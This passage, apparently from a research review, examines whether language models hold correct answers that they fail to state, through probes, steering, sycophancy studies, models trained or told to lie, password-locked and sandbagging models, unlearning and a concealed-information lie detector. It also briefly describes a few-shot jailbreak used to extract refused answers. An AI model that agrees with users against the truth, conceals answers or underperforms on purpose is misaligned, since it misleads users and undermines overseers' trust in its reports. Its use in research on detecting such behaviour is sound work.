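| Steerling: switch off hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: switch off random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
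| Qwen: strengthen hazard features at layer 14 | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: add "detected hazard" direction, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: add random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen: add "detected hazard" direction, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Without the random controls, the first row might have looked like a partial success. The last row is more promising. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at strength 10, but at strength 5 a random direction corrected 3 hazards and lost 9. These counts cover only hazardous cases, so a push that made the model more likely to treat any message as hazardous would produce the same pattern, much as moving a threshold would.

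Basu and colleagues think the row of zeros arose because later layers compensated for the change using copies of the same information. If this backup problem explains the result, the zeros don't show that the model ignores the hazard features. But strengthening random features also changed nothing, so the changes may have been too weak to affect any reply. Probing the later layers would help distinguish these explanations, because compensation should return the probe's reading to normal.

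An informal experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, published online, found a similar mismatch with questions that have no answer. A probe separated answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% accuracy, averaged over the two groups, but the model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and 27.4% of the answerable ones. Its refusals were therefore almost unrelated to what the probe detected. Among the unanswerable questions, the signal of unanswerability was on average slightly stronger for those the model answered, whereas it would be expected to be weaker for them if it triggered refusals.

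The signal may not have represented answerability. The answerable questions came from existing quizzes, while the others were often subjective or hypothetical, and a probe could detect that difference in style. Also, a model that discusses a subjective question instead of declining to answer it hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

### Detecting an error without avoiding it

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong one, for example by adding 1 to it or multiplying it by 10. In all five model configurations they tested, a probe distinguished corrupted from clean problems with an AUROC above 0.98. The AUROC stayed above 0.91 on kinds of error that were not in the probe's training data.

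Among the corrupted problems, however, the probe's score did not predict whether the error would make the final answer wrong (AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53). The models that answered without extended reasoning never expressed doubt in 258 attempts each.

The probe detected that something earlier was wrong, but it didn't find the right answer. A model may detect a suspicious number without being able to correct it, and these models solved only 23 to 31% of the problems even when the earlier steps were correct. What looks like keeping quiet about a mistake may therefore not be concealment. The signal's failure to predict outcomes is also weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. If the signal is close to its maximum in every corrupted problem, it varies too little to predict which ones go wrong, even if the model does use it.

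Goel and colleagues also had the models redo the corrupted step. The probe had flagged 96 to 100% of the corrupted problems, and after the redo it flagged only 32 to 39%, but the final answers did not improve correspondingly. They conclude that the signal isn't necessarily the immediate cause of the wrong answers, and they claim only that it is decodable. Their experiment couldn't establish more because they changed the text and not the signal itself.

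Failing to report information is also different from failing to use it. The models in *Structured but Silent* were much worse than probes at naming the abilities a request called for, but they might still choose a suitable tool, just as a native speaker can follow a grammatical rule without being able to state it. An experimenter could test whether a decodable label is reportable, in the sense Anthropic's researchers use, by changing the label and checking separately what the model does and what it reports.

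### Putting unused information to work

If a model fails to use correct information because the information lies along the wrong directions, moving it should improve the answers. Park and colleagues tried this with a method called KAPPA. It uses their two probes, one for the correct option and one for the option the model is about to choose. Leaving out constant terms, it changes the hidden state to:

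h′ = h + P(PᵀP)⁻¹(Kᵀh − Pᵀh)

The columns of K are the weights of the knowledge probe, and those of P are the weights of the prediction probe. The bracket on the right is the difference between the two probes' scores for each option. The rest of the formula finds the smallest change to h that makes the prediction probe give the scores that the knowledge probe gave before the change. For example, if the prediction probe scored option B highest and the knowledge probe scored C highest, the prediction probe scores C highest after the change.

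| Model and questions | Original accuracy | With KAPPA | Knowledge probe alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, misconceptions | 56.7% | 73.5% | 76.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, misconceptions | 58.8% | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, age stereotypes | 59.9% | 76.8% | 89.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics | 32.6% | 36.6% | 36.6% |

The figures for KAPPA come from the version that alters six layers. Unlike the directions taken from written reasoning, KAPPA doesn't need the answer to the question it is applied to. It learns a fixed rule from other questions, so anything specific to the new question must come from the hidden state. Ordinary steering, which adds the same direction for every question, raised Llama's accuracy on misconceptions only to 62.3%. This is fairly strong evidence that the hidden states held usable information about which option was correct.

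The accuracy gain from KAPPA is weaker evidence that the model had its own answer and failed to use it. KAPPA copies in the verdict of a probe trained on correct answers, so it adds a connection that the model didn't have. If the probe had learned that the most cautious option is usually right in questions about misconceptions, copying its verdict would raise accuracy just as well. The transfer between datasets doesn't rule this out, because most probes trained on one set of questions helped little on another. However, probes trained on misconceptions did help with age stereotypes, where the options had different labels.

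When Park and colleagues removed the options and let Qwen answer questions about misconceptions in its own words, KAPPA raised the model's accuracy from 41.7% to 44.2%. On school mathematics, accuracy fell from 91.6% to 90.7%. The researchers altered only one layer in this test, and the same version had raised Qwen's multiple-choice accuracy on misconceptions by only 1.8 points, so the small gain without options doesn't show that the method needs them.

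The improvement also doesn't show why the model had failed to use the information. Overwriting the model's choice with the knowledge probe's answer would raise accuracy even if the model had recognised the correct option and avoided it. To distinguish that case from a missing connection between the internal answer and the output, an experimenter would have to change only the internal answer, without overwriting the model's choice, and see whether the output moves away from the new answer or stays the same.

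## Outputs trained toward imitation or approval

A model may also not state a correct answer it represents because its training rewarded something other than correctness. Developers first train a language model to predict text that people wrote, then usually train it further on people's judgments of its replies. Both stages usually favor true answers, but the first rewards repeating misconceptions that people often write, and the second rewards agreeing with people when they prefer agreement. A model could therefore represent the right answer and still output the popular or agreeable one, which is more than a simple failure but not clearly concealment.

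### Predicting what people write

For each token in the training text, the first stage penalises the model by −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Suppose that 70% of the texts that discuss cracking your knuckles claim it causes arthritis, and 30% deny it. If the model gives the claim a probability of p, its average penalty is:

penalty = −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

If people repeat a myth in 70% of the training texts where it could come up, the training penalty is smallest when the model gives the myth a probability of 0.7. The output therefore tracks how often people write a claim, whether or not it is true. Distinguishing the myth from its correction still helps the model predict text, because a medical textbook and a chat between friends continue differently. A probe might find that distinction in the hidden states even when the myth is the most likely continuation.

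*TruthfulQA* (2021) is a benchmark of questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. It distinguishes imitative falsehoods, which the training objective encourages, from falsehoods with other causes, such as odd wording. Larger models did worse on it at the time, as expected if models that predict human text better also predict human mistakes better. Tests with reworded questions suggested that odd wording did not explain most of the errors. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, classifies this result as unwanted imitation.

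### Steering a model away from misconceptions

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used the benchmark to compare what a model writes with what a probe can read. They paired its 817 questions with true and false answers, 5,918 pairs in all, and ran them through LLaMA 7B. Each attention layer consists of parallel parts called heads, and they trained a separate linear probe on each head's output at the last token. The best probe judged 83.3% of held-out pairs correctly. They report a 40% difference between the probe's accuracy and that of the model's written answers.

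These two accuracies measure different tasks. The probe judged supplied answers, while the model had to write its own. Always answering "false" would have been right about 56% of the time on the probe's task. The researchers also split the question-answer pairs at random, and with about seven answers per question, a probe had usually been trained on other answers to the questions it was tested on. They picked the best head using the same held-out pairs that produced the 83.3%.

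The researchers then steered the model by shifting the outputs of the attention heads whose probes were most accurate. They shifted these outputs in a direction associated with truth at every token the model wrote. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the shift raised truthfulness from 32.5% to 65.1%. A stronger shift made the model somewhat less helpful. The benchmark counts "I have no comment" as truthful, so the researchers also scored how informative the answers were.

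The shift is the same for every question, so it can't supply the answer to any one of them. This suggests that Alpaca already had some relevant information. But the benchmark is built from misconceptions, so a general push away from popular claims would also raise the score, even if the model hadn't identified which claims were false. Li, Patel and colleagues don't claim to understand what the shift does to the model's representations.

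Park and colleagues later found a smaller effect in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. Ordinary steering raised the model's accuracy on misconceptions by less than 6 points, leaving it well below their probe's. The probe and the model chose from the same listed options, so this is better evidence of a gap than the original 40%.

### Copying wrong examples

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt studied imitation within a single prompt in *Overthinking the Truth* (2023). They gave 11 models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task, then had them label a new item. In some prompts the example labels were correct, and in others they were systematically swapped, so that every vegetable, for instance, was labelled "sport". The researchers used the logit lens, which applies a model's output map to the hidden state of an earlier layer, to see what the model would have answered at that layer.

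In early layers, accuracy was similar with correct and swapped examples. It then diverged sharply, between layers 13 and 14 on most datasets for GPT-J. Accuracy with swapped examples fell after that point, so the middle layers were more accurate than the last one. The table shows average accuracy over 14 datasets for the whole model and for the model with its late layers disabled. The researchers set the thresholds separately for each dataset, so a constant preference for one label can't explain the results.

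| Model | Swapped labels, whole model | Swapped labels, late layers off | Correct labels, whole model | Correct labels, late layers off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

The standard errors are about 1.5 points, so only GPT-J shows a clear gain. Even in GPT-J, disabling the late layers closed less than half of the 28-point gap between correct and swapped labels, because much of the gap had already appeared by layer 16. Part of the later increase came from heads that copy labels from similar earlier examples, and removing five of these heads shrank the gap by 38.9% on average.

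This case is awkward for the working definition of concealment. To follow the swapped labels, a model has to identify a beet as a vegetable before it outputs "sport", so its wrong answer depends on its having the right one. But the examples have in effect redefined the labels, and "sport" is correct under the new ones. A model that outputs it is answering the question the prompt poses, so it isn't withholding anything.

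### Rewarding agreement

In the second stage of training, developers reward replies that people prefer. Suppose raters give c points for a correct answer and g points for agreeing with the user. A correct answer earns both when the user is right. When the user is wrong, it earns only c while agreeing earns g, so training favours agreement if g is larger than c. If raters can't tell which answer is correct, c is zero and the output tracks what they are likely to approve of.

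Researchers call excessive agreement sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found it in a range of commercial assistants and traced it partly to human preference judgments that reward agreement (summarised in *Not One Belief*, 2026).

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, measured how often seven models of about 7 billion parameters chose a user's wrong answer. The researchers put a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B", before each question in MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. The models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average, with a range of 46.6% to 95.1% across models. These rates include questions that the models would have got wrong anyway. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a rate of only 8.5% for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on the science questions in MMLU. The rate was even lower when the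 model's original answer was correct or the model was more confident in it.

Approval training can't be the only cause. Two of the seven models that Wang and colleagues tested, OPT and Pythia, had no such training, and even the lowest rate in the group was well above the 25% expected from guessing.

### Where the correct answer goes

When a user states a wrong opinion, the model could form the correct answer in earlier layers and overwrite it in later ones. The correct answer could also remain but influence the output less than the opinion does. Or it might never form at the last token, where the model selects its answer.

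Wang and colleagues conclude that the correct answer never forms in the model when the user states an incorrect opinion. They applied the logit lens to Llama 3.1 8B and found no clear preference among the options in early layers. When the prompt included no opinion, a preference for the correct answer developed from about layer 16. When the user gave an incorrect opinion, the preference moved towards the user's answer, and a strong preference for the correct one never appeared. The logit lens can't detect information outside the output directions, so the correct answer could still have been present in another form.

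They also swapped hidden states between the two runs. Swapping in one direction reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%, and swapping in the other raised it to 47%. This is weak evidence about where the opinion takes effect, because they made the swap at layer 32, the model's last. By then the model has nearly finished computing its answer.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, located the effect more precisely in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They kept only science questions that a model answered correctly both before and after they swapped the letters of the options. At least one wrong opinion changed Llama's answer on 32.8% of these questions. The researchers then copied states, layer by layer, from the run without an opinion into the run with one. In Llama, the opinion began to have an effect at the last token around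 layer 12, before the answer reached that token at layer 17.

A few attention heads accounted for most of this early effect. Among questions where Llama had always given the user's answer, replacing the outputs of four heads with those from the run without an opinion cut the rate from 100% to 13.5%. Probes on the early heads could identify the user's answer but were little help in identifying the correct one. Later heads normally fetched the correct answer, but they fetched the user's answer when the user had stated an opinion. So the correct answer mostly failed to reach the last token because the opinion had redirected the heads that would have brought it there.

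The early heads do more than copy a letter, because most of them also mattered when the user described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element" without naming it.

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, found a similar redirection in four model families when the models were given a passage supporting a wrong option. In Llama 3, one head in layer 17 copied whichever option it attended to. When persuasion succeeded, the head's output jumped from the correct option to the wrong one, with no gradual loss of confidence. The same mechanism appeared when the persuasive text was an instruction in a web document and there was no user whose approval the model could seek.

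Later training seems to strengthen this mechanism rather than create it. Chen and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction training. Seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same in both versions, but the average effect of the top ten grew from 0.051 to 0.116. The heads that fetch answers hardly changed, at 0.117 and 0.118. Preference training may therefore amplify a habit learned from human text, where an answer that somebody has just stated often comes up again.

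### Evidence that the answer survives

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, argue that an authority's opinion erases the correct answer. They gave three models medical exam questions with a wrong hint, such as "A person who is Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is B." They trained probes on runs without a hint to read the correct option, then applied them to runs with one. On the questions where Gemma 2 9B gave the physician's wrong answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% in late layers.

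Guessing would have given 25%, so the probes were reading the hinted answer, as the researchers recognise. But this doesn't show that the correct answer is gone. The probes were trained on runs without a hint, where the model answered correctly, so the correct option was also the one it was about to choose. The probes may have learned to read the model's choice, much as Jayabahu's ally-trained probes learned to read the prescribed answer. The researchers also trained a non-linear probe on the same runs, but this doesn't remove the ambiguity. Resolving it would require training a probe on hinted runs, with the correct option as the label.

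One of their examples also counts against erasure. Gemma reasoned correctly that a patient with diabetes would have low bicarbonate, then chose the hinted option, which listed bicarbonate as raised. The model evidently still had access to the medical facts.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) avoids the ambiguity by comparing cases where the model agrees with a user who is right and cases where it agrees with a user who is wrong. A single direction in the middle layers separated the two with an AUROC above 0.97. Since the output is the same in both, the direction can't simply track agreement. It might track how plausible the user's claim sounds, but the model does seem to retain something related to the truth.

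Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that models register the user's error but other influences outweigh it. In 12 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, he identified the attention heads whose outputs differed most between right and wrong user opinions, and those whose outputs differed most between true and false statements. The median overlap between the two sets of top heads was 67%. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised its agreement with wrong users from 28% to 81%, which indicates that these heads normally help the model resist wrong opinions. Its factual accuracy barely changed, from 69% to 70%.

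The title of Pandey's paper claims more than this. Chen and colleagues object that comparing right with wrong opinions probably selects heads that track truth, which makes the overlap less surprising. Gemma also resisted the wrong opinion most of the time, so a signal averaged over all the prompts may come mainly from the cases where it resisted. To show that the model registers an error and agrees anyway, Pandey would need to find the signal in the cases where Gemma agreed.

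The results are compatible if an opinion redirects the model's search for an answer while a weaker signal of error pushes the other way. This would also explain why the 70-billion-parameter Llama gave in to the opinion less often when it was more confident.

Even if some signal survives, probes don't yet detect it reliably. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes trained on four other kinds of truth did not generalise to sycophantic lying. *The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026) used a truth probe to estimate a model's internal belief and measured how far its written explanation diverged from that belief. This gap predicted sycophancy with AUROCs of 0.73 for Gemma 2B, 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.55 for Qwen3 1.7B. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) used probes to predict sycophancy directly, but such a probe can succeed without detecting the correct answer. Predicting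 sycophancy may not even require the hidden states. In *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), a study of models that reason in writing, probes did 15.2% better than text-only classifiers on a Llama model but 8.7% worse on a Falcon model.

### Whether agreeing with a wrong user is concealment

There is a reasonable case that agreeing with a user's wrong answer is concealment when the model can give the right one. The models that Chen and colleagues studied gave the right answer whenever nobody had offered an opinion. They gave different answers to people with different views, and agreed with each user who was wrong. The working definition requires no motive, and the stick insect that Smith and colleagues mention deceives without representing anybody's beliefs. Preference training also selects replies for their effect on people, somewhat as evolution selected the insect's shape.

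But the definition requires a process that responds to the model's having the answer. Suppose the user believes the answer is B. A sycophantic model says B whether it would otherwise have said C or D, so its output depends on the user's view, not on the answer that this view displaces. Jayabahu's deceptive model, by contrast, told rivals the opposite of the secret bit, so its answer changed whenever the bit did. A sycophantic model needn't represent an aim to mislead anyone, or even the fact that the user is wrong.

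The opinion may also have changed the model's own answer, in which case the model is not concealing a different one. Joswin and colleagues found that a physician's wrong hint reduced accuracy to between 15% and 34%, while the same hint from a first-year student had much less effect. This looks like deference to evidence, since a physician's view is evidence about a medical question. In the study by Wang and colleagues, claimed expertise made almost no difference, but models agreed with an opinion 13.6% more often on average when it was in the first person than when it was in the third. This looks more like a response to the person speaking, because putting an opinion in the first person does not make it better evidence.

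An experimenter could test for concealment by holding the user's opinion fixed, changing only the model's internal answer, and observing the output. If the model keeps repeating the user's answer, the opinion has replaced the internal answer in the output. If a stronger internal answer makes the model more likely to state it, the opinion only outweighs that answer. Only a model that moves away from its internal answer, whichever answer that is, would be concealing it. The test needs questions with at least three options, because on a yes-or-no question, agreeing with a wrong user and avoiding the right answer produce the same output.

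When Pandey silenced the error signal in Gemma, the model agreed with wrong users far more. If it had been agreeing with them because it had registered their errors, silencing the signal should have made it agree less.

The closest thing to concealment in these studies occurs when the user offers no answer and only says, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Chen and colleagues found that this changed Llama's correct answer on 38.6% of questions and Mistral's on 10.7%. In Llama, the change involved a substantially different set of attention heads. Several of them encoded the correct answer after the challenge, and the researchers think they suppress it. Such a process would come close to meeting the definition of concealment, because it would use a representation of the correct answer to make that answer less likely.

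However, they used only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so the correct answer was also the one the user had just rejected. If the experiment were repeated with wrong first answers and the heads lowered the wrong answer, they would be responding to the rejection. If they instead lowered the correct answer, which the model had never stated, that would be concealment. *Not One Belief* reports that challenges of this kind make models give up correct answers but don't lead them to correct wrong ones. A model that avoided correct answers would behave this way, but so would one that never had the right answer to the questions it got wrong.

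## Models made to withhold answers

When a sycophantic model answers wrongly, it is hard to tell whether it is concealing the correct answer or has changed its answer, because the user's opinion may have altered what the model works out. Researchers can remove some of this uncertainty by training or instructing a model to answer wrongly, or not at all, under some condition, and checking that it can answer correctly otherwise. They can then test whether the withheld answer stays readable in the hidden states.

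### Wrong answers for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues built 96 such models for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* in 2023. They took eight existing models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and trained a separate copy of each on each of twelve sets of two-choice questions. The resulting "quirky" models answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and follow a faulty rule when it names Bob. For addition, the faulty rule is to accept a result only if it equals the true sum with its first digit raised by one, so the model accepts 12 + 34 = 56 and rejects 12 + 34 = 46. For questions about who wrote a book, the rule is to accept anyone with the author's first name.

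The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts, where the model is right, and applied them to Bob's, where it often isn't. They reported the results as a share of the gap between a floor and a ceiling:

share recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict the correct answers in Alice's prompts. A probe that reproduced Bob's mistakes would therefore recover about 0% of the gap between them, and one that predicted the correct answers as well in Bob's prompts as in Alice's would recover about 100%.

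| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | Floor | Ceiling | Share recovered by best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's questions | Bob's questions | 0.53 | 0.89 | 89% |
| Alice's easiest quarter | Bob's hardest quarter | 0.53 | 0.87 | 75% |

The best method was logistic regression on pairs of hidden states, one for each possible answer. Recovering 89% of the gap corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.85. The 75% figure, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.79, comes from a harder test in which the prompts mentioned Bob and the questions were more difficult than any the probe had trained on. This test is closer to the diamond-in-the-vault problem, where people can label only the simple cases.

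These results come from a layer that the researchers selected using only Alice's prompts, the earliest one where a probe reached 95% of its best performance above chance. In later layers, probes trained on Alice's prompts sometimes followed Bob's answers instead, which is possible because, as Jayabahu showed, honest examples cannot separate the truth from the prescribed answer. Those layers still contained the correct answers, since a probe trained on Bob's own prompts with the correct answers as labels scored about 0.86 at the last layer, almost the same as for Alice.

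Mallen and colleagues also tried to flag Bob's answers without any examples of them. They recorded the outputs of the probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new question departed from that pattern. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. The method was probably responding to more than Bob's name, because it did worse on the three sets of questions where the model had barely learned to treat Bob differently.

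Most of Bob's errors don't fit the definition of concealment well. In four of the twelve sets, the question is about what Bob thinks, such as whether he thinks a certain city is in the Northern hemisphere. If he does, "yes" is a true answer even if the city is in Australia. In other sets, Bob's rule doesn't involve the correct answer. For example, he calls a review positive if it contains a word from a list of positive words, which a model can check without working out what the reviewer thought. Sums are closer to concealment, because the model would normally need the true result to determine which wrong one to accept.

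The quirky models mainly show that a correct answer can remain decodable while another rule determines the output. They are weaker evidence that the model uses the correct answer to produce the wrong one. When the researchers altered middle-layer hidden states along the probes' directions, the output changed relatively little, even though the probes were best at reading the truth in those layers.

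### Instructions to lie

A simpler method is to tell the model to give false answers. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked models to label factual statements "True" or "False". One prompt told the model to be honest, another gave no instruction about honesty, and a third told it to be dishonest and assess the statement incorrectly.

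The models followed the dishonest instruction unevenly, although the paper claims they followed it readily. On plain statements, Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the truth 97.1% of the time under the honest prompt and 10.3% under the dishonest one. Under the dishonest prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Llama still agreed with the truth 60.2% of the time, and Mistral 7B 92.2%. (One sentence in the paper suggests that these scores might measure agreement with the instructed lie instead. Mistral would then have mostly obeyed and the small Llama mostly disobeyed, so obedience would be just as uneven.) Gemma 2 2B scored within 0.1 percentage points of 50% on three balanced sets, which is what a model would score if it gave the same answer every time, such as "False". A model that did this would not be hiding what it had worked out about each statement.

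Long and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to predict the answer that the prompt called for. Under the dishonest prompt, that answer is always the opposite of the truth, so reversing the probe's prediction predicts the truth with the same accuracy. At its best layer, the more accurate kind of probe scored 84% under the honest prompt and 80% under the dishonest one in Llama, and 86% and 87% in Gemma. The truth was therefore about as easy to decode when the models were told to lie as when they were told to be honest.

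Long and colleagues suggest that the model keeps its factual signal intact and switches to the opposite word late in its processing. They base this on the claim that a single boundary in the middle layers predicts the instructed answer under all three prompts. But they trained a separate probe for each prompt, so the boundaries may well differ. They acknowledge that probing can't establish how the switch happens.

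They also used sparse autoencoders to compare the features active under each prompt. In Llama, the honest and dishonest prompts produced sharply different features from about layer 10 to layer 16, while the honest and neutral prompts produced similar ones throughout. A few features were active almost only under one kind of instruction. These features might represent lying, but they might just as well respond to words like "dishonest" and "deceptive" in the prompt. Comparing cases where the model obeyed an instruction to lie with cases where it told the truth anyway would help show which, since the wording is the same in both.

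Probes trained on ordinary statements may also miss lies told under other instructions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* includes a dataset in which the user expects false statements, so a true one goes against what the user wants. Probes trained on any one of five ordinary kinds of truth did poorly on this dataset, but a probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well. The information was decodable here too, but finding it required training on examples of the unusual situation.

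### Declining to answer

A model can withhold an answer without saying anything false. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (Shrivastava and Holtzman, 2025) tested three instruction-trained models on questions they often refuse to answer, such as what the average IQ is of people in a certain occupation. The models refused 63% of the time on average.

The researchers used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals, to obtain the answers the models withheld. One jailbreak placed five examples with made-up numbers for invented occupations, such as "Lunar Botanists", before the real question. In a separate run, the researchers gave the model a harmless sentence such as "This document describes accountants". They then trained a linear probe to predict the jailbroken answer from the model's hidden states in the harmless run.

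For Gemma 2 9B, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the jailbroken answers was around 0.7 for most questions, and above 0.9 for some. The two smaller models gave weaker results. Gemma rarely or never refused some of these questions, so the results for those questions provide little evidence about withheld answers.

The jailbroken answers are also not known to be correct. Many of the questions have no reliable answer, and Shrivastava and Holtzman neither have nor endorse true values for them. The probe predicts the number that the model gives when jailbroken, which may be a stereotype or a guess. The model may not have had that number before the jailbreak. The hidden states for "accountants" presumably contain information about education and income, and a linear probe can itself combine these into an estimate of what the model would say about IQ.

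Two further experiments partly address this objection. In the first, Shrivastava and Holtzman trained probes on the hidden states and answers of a base model, which answers such questions without a jailbreak. These probes sometimes predicted the jailbroken answers of the model's instruction-trained version, so later training had left some of the relevant structure in place. In the second, they had the models compare pairs of occupations or countries, and turned the choices into a ranking. For IQ and for the percentage of women in an occupation, the probe's predictions had a rank correlation of more than 0.7 with this ranking. Shrivastava and Holtzman conclude that the model actively uses the information the probe decodes. The correlation fits that conclusion, but would also appear if the choices and the predictions both depended on something else, such as how much training a job requires.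 The researchers did not change the information to see whether the choices changed.

The models seem to refuse because of the question. Their refusals would be concealment if they were refusing because of the answers they had. Gemma 2 9B refused to give the IQ of an occupation 80% of the time, of a political leader 98% of the time, and of a person who doesn't exist 99.8% of the time. It refused most often for the nonexistent people, about whom there was no answer to hide.

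*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes test models that fit the definition better. One learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", "moon" or "flag", without ever saying it. The model avoided that word because it was the secret. Another learned to answer questions as if the user were a woman, or in other versions a man, while denying that it knew the user's gender. The withheld information shapes the hints and advice these models give.

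### A concealed information test

In the Concealed Information Test, an investigator reads a suspect a list of details, including one that only somebody involved in the crime would recognise. If the murder weapon was a rope, the list might also include a knife and a pistol. The investigator looks for a stronger bodily response to the rope, so the test doesn't depend on a confession.

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, a preprint from September, applies this idea to multiple-choice questions. The model reads a question with its options, and the method takes the hidden state x at the last token of each option. It then uses questions that the model answers correctly to find a direction:

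w = average over known questions of (x for the correct option − mean x for the wrong options)

Each option j in a new question gets a score, which is its projection onto that direction:

r_j = x_j · w

The highest-scoring option counts as the one the model represents as correct. Cross-validation selects the layer, using separate questions to fit and test the direction.

A model told to lie might name Sydney as the capital of Australia. If the scores are 1.6 for Canberra, 0.4 for Melbourne, 0.3 for Sydney and 0.1 for Perth, then under this method the model counts as having recognised Canberra.

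Dingeto tested eight models from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families after telling them to give answers that contradicted what they knew. The method recovered the withheld answer 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 28% to 40% on questions whose answers the models did not know. Guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time.

The paper calls the method "reference-free", which is somewhat generous. The method doesn't need a second model known to be honest, but its main version needs an answer key to establish which questions the model gets right. Ten known questions were enough to reach 82% accuracy on Gemma 2 9B. Another version finds candidate directions without labels, by looking for the greatest variation among options to the same question, but Dingeto still used labels to choose among them. This version was nearly as accurate as the main one on two sets of questions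 and less so on a third.

### Whether the test reads the lie

When a question has only two options, a probe can find the truth by detecting the model's false answer and picking the other option. Such a probe scored 98.5% in one of Dingeto's checks. Its accuracy fell to chance when Dingeto trained it on honest runs and tested it on deceptive ones, because the relation between the model's output and the truth had changed.

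The new method passed that check. It also used questions with more than two options, where ruling out the model's answer doesn't reveal the right one. If the direction had tracked the option the model was about to choose, it would have picked out the lie in the deceptive runs, but it did not do so in any model. A classifier that used only the text of the options was right about 30% of the time in a related test, so clues in the wording explain little.

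The direction also transferred well between subjects. When Dingeto fitted it on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, it was right 81.5% of the time on general exam questions. With the two sets of questions swapped, it was right 80.3% of the time. This transfer is much better than Orgad and colleagues found, probably because every question here has the same format and the probe only has to compare options the model has just read.

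The signal is strongest in the middle of the network. In Gemma 2 9B, recognition reached 85% at layer 24, but in the late layers it fell towards the level for unknown questions. The method is also sensitive to technical choices. In a Gemma 3 model, a few very large numbers in the hidden states dominated the scores, and Dingeto raised recognition from 38.9% to 73.5% by rescaling them.

### Withholding and unlearning

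Dingeto then tried the method on models that failed because of their training rather than their prompt. Some came from other researchers. A password-locked model answers well only when the prompt contains a password. A circuit-broken model has had training meant to disrupt harmful answers.

Unlearning, by contrast, is meant to remove knowledge. One technique, RMU, disrupts the model's internal representations of a topic, and another, NPO, trains the model not to give the answers it should forget. The table gives the share of known questions on which the method picked the correct option, with the share for unknown questions as a baseline.

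| Model | Change to the model | Recognition | Unknown questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Trained to answer wrongly without a trigger | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Trained to imitate a weaker model | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Password-locked | 0.93 | about 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Circuit-broken | 0.90 | about 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Unlearning with RMU | 0.39, from 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Unlearning with RMU | 0.36, from 0.85 | 0.35 |
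| Qwen 2.5 7B | Unlearning with NPO | 0.38, from 0.85 | 0.35 |

The contrast is large, and it appears in models that Dingeto did not build. Wrong answers alone could not show it, since a model that withholds the correct answer and a model that has lost it may give the same wrong answer. The result was weakest for the most natural form of underperformance, in which the model had learned to imitate a weaker one. Recognition was then 0.63 on the questions it got wrong and 0.81 on all the questions it knew. The questions that a weak model gets wrong may be harder, so their signal could have been fainter from the start.

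The fall after unlearning could occur even if the weights still contained recoverable knowledge, because RMU works by disrupting representations, which the test reads. Other researchers have restored much of the supposedly removed ability with a little further training. Dingeto accepts this, and counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back.

Unlearning that was meant to affect only cybersecurity lowered recognition to 0.34 for that subject, but it also lowered recognition from 0.91 to 0.68 for biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 for chemistry. A low reading can therefore reflect damage to related knowledge. It can also mean that the model never had the knowledge, because the method can't distinguish what a model has forgotten from what it never learned.

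### Steering the model's choice

To test whether the model uses the direction, Dingeto took questions that Gemma 2 9B could answer and added the direction to the hidden states at a wrong option. Gemma then chose that option 18.9% of the time. Random directions had this effect 0.5% of the time, and a direction taken from the output weights for the option's letter never did. The effect also appeared in Phi-4, which chose the steered option 12.2% of the time.

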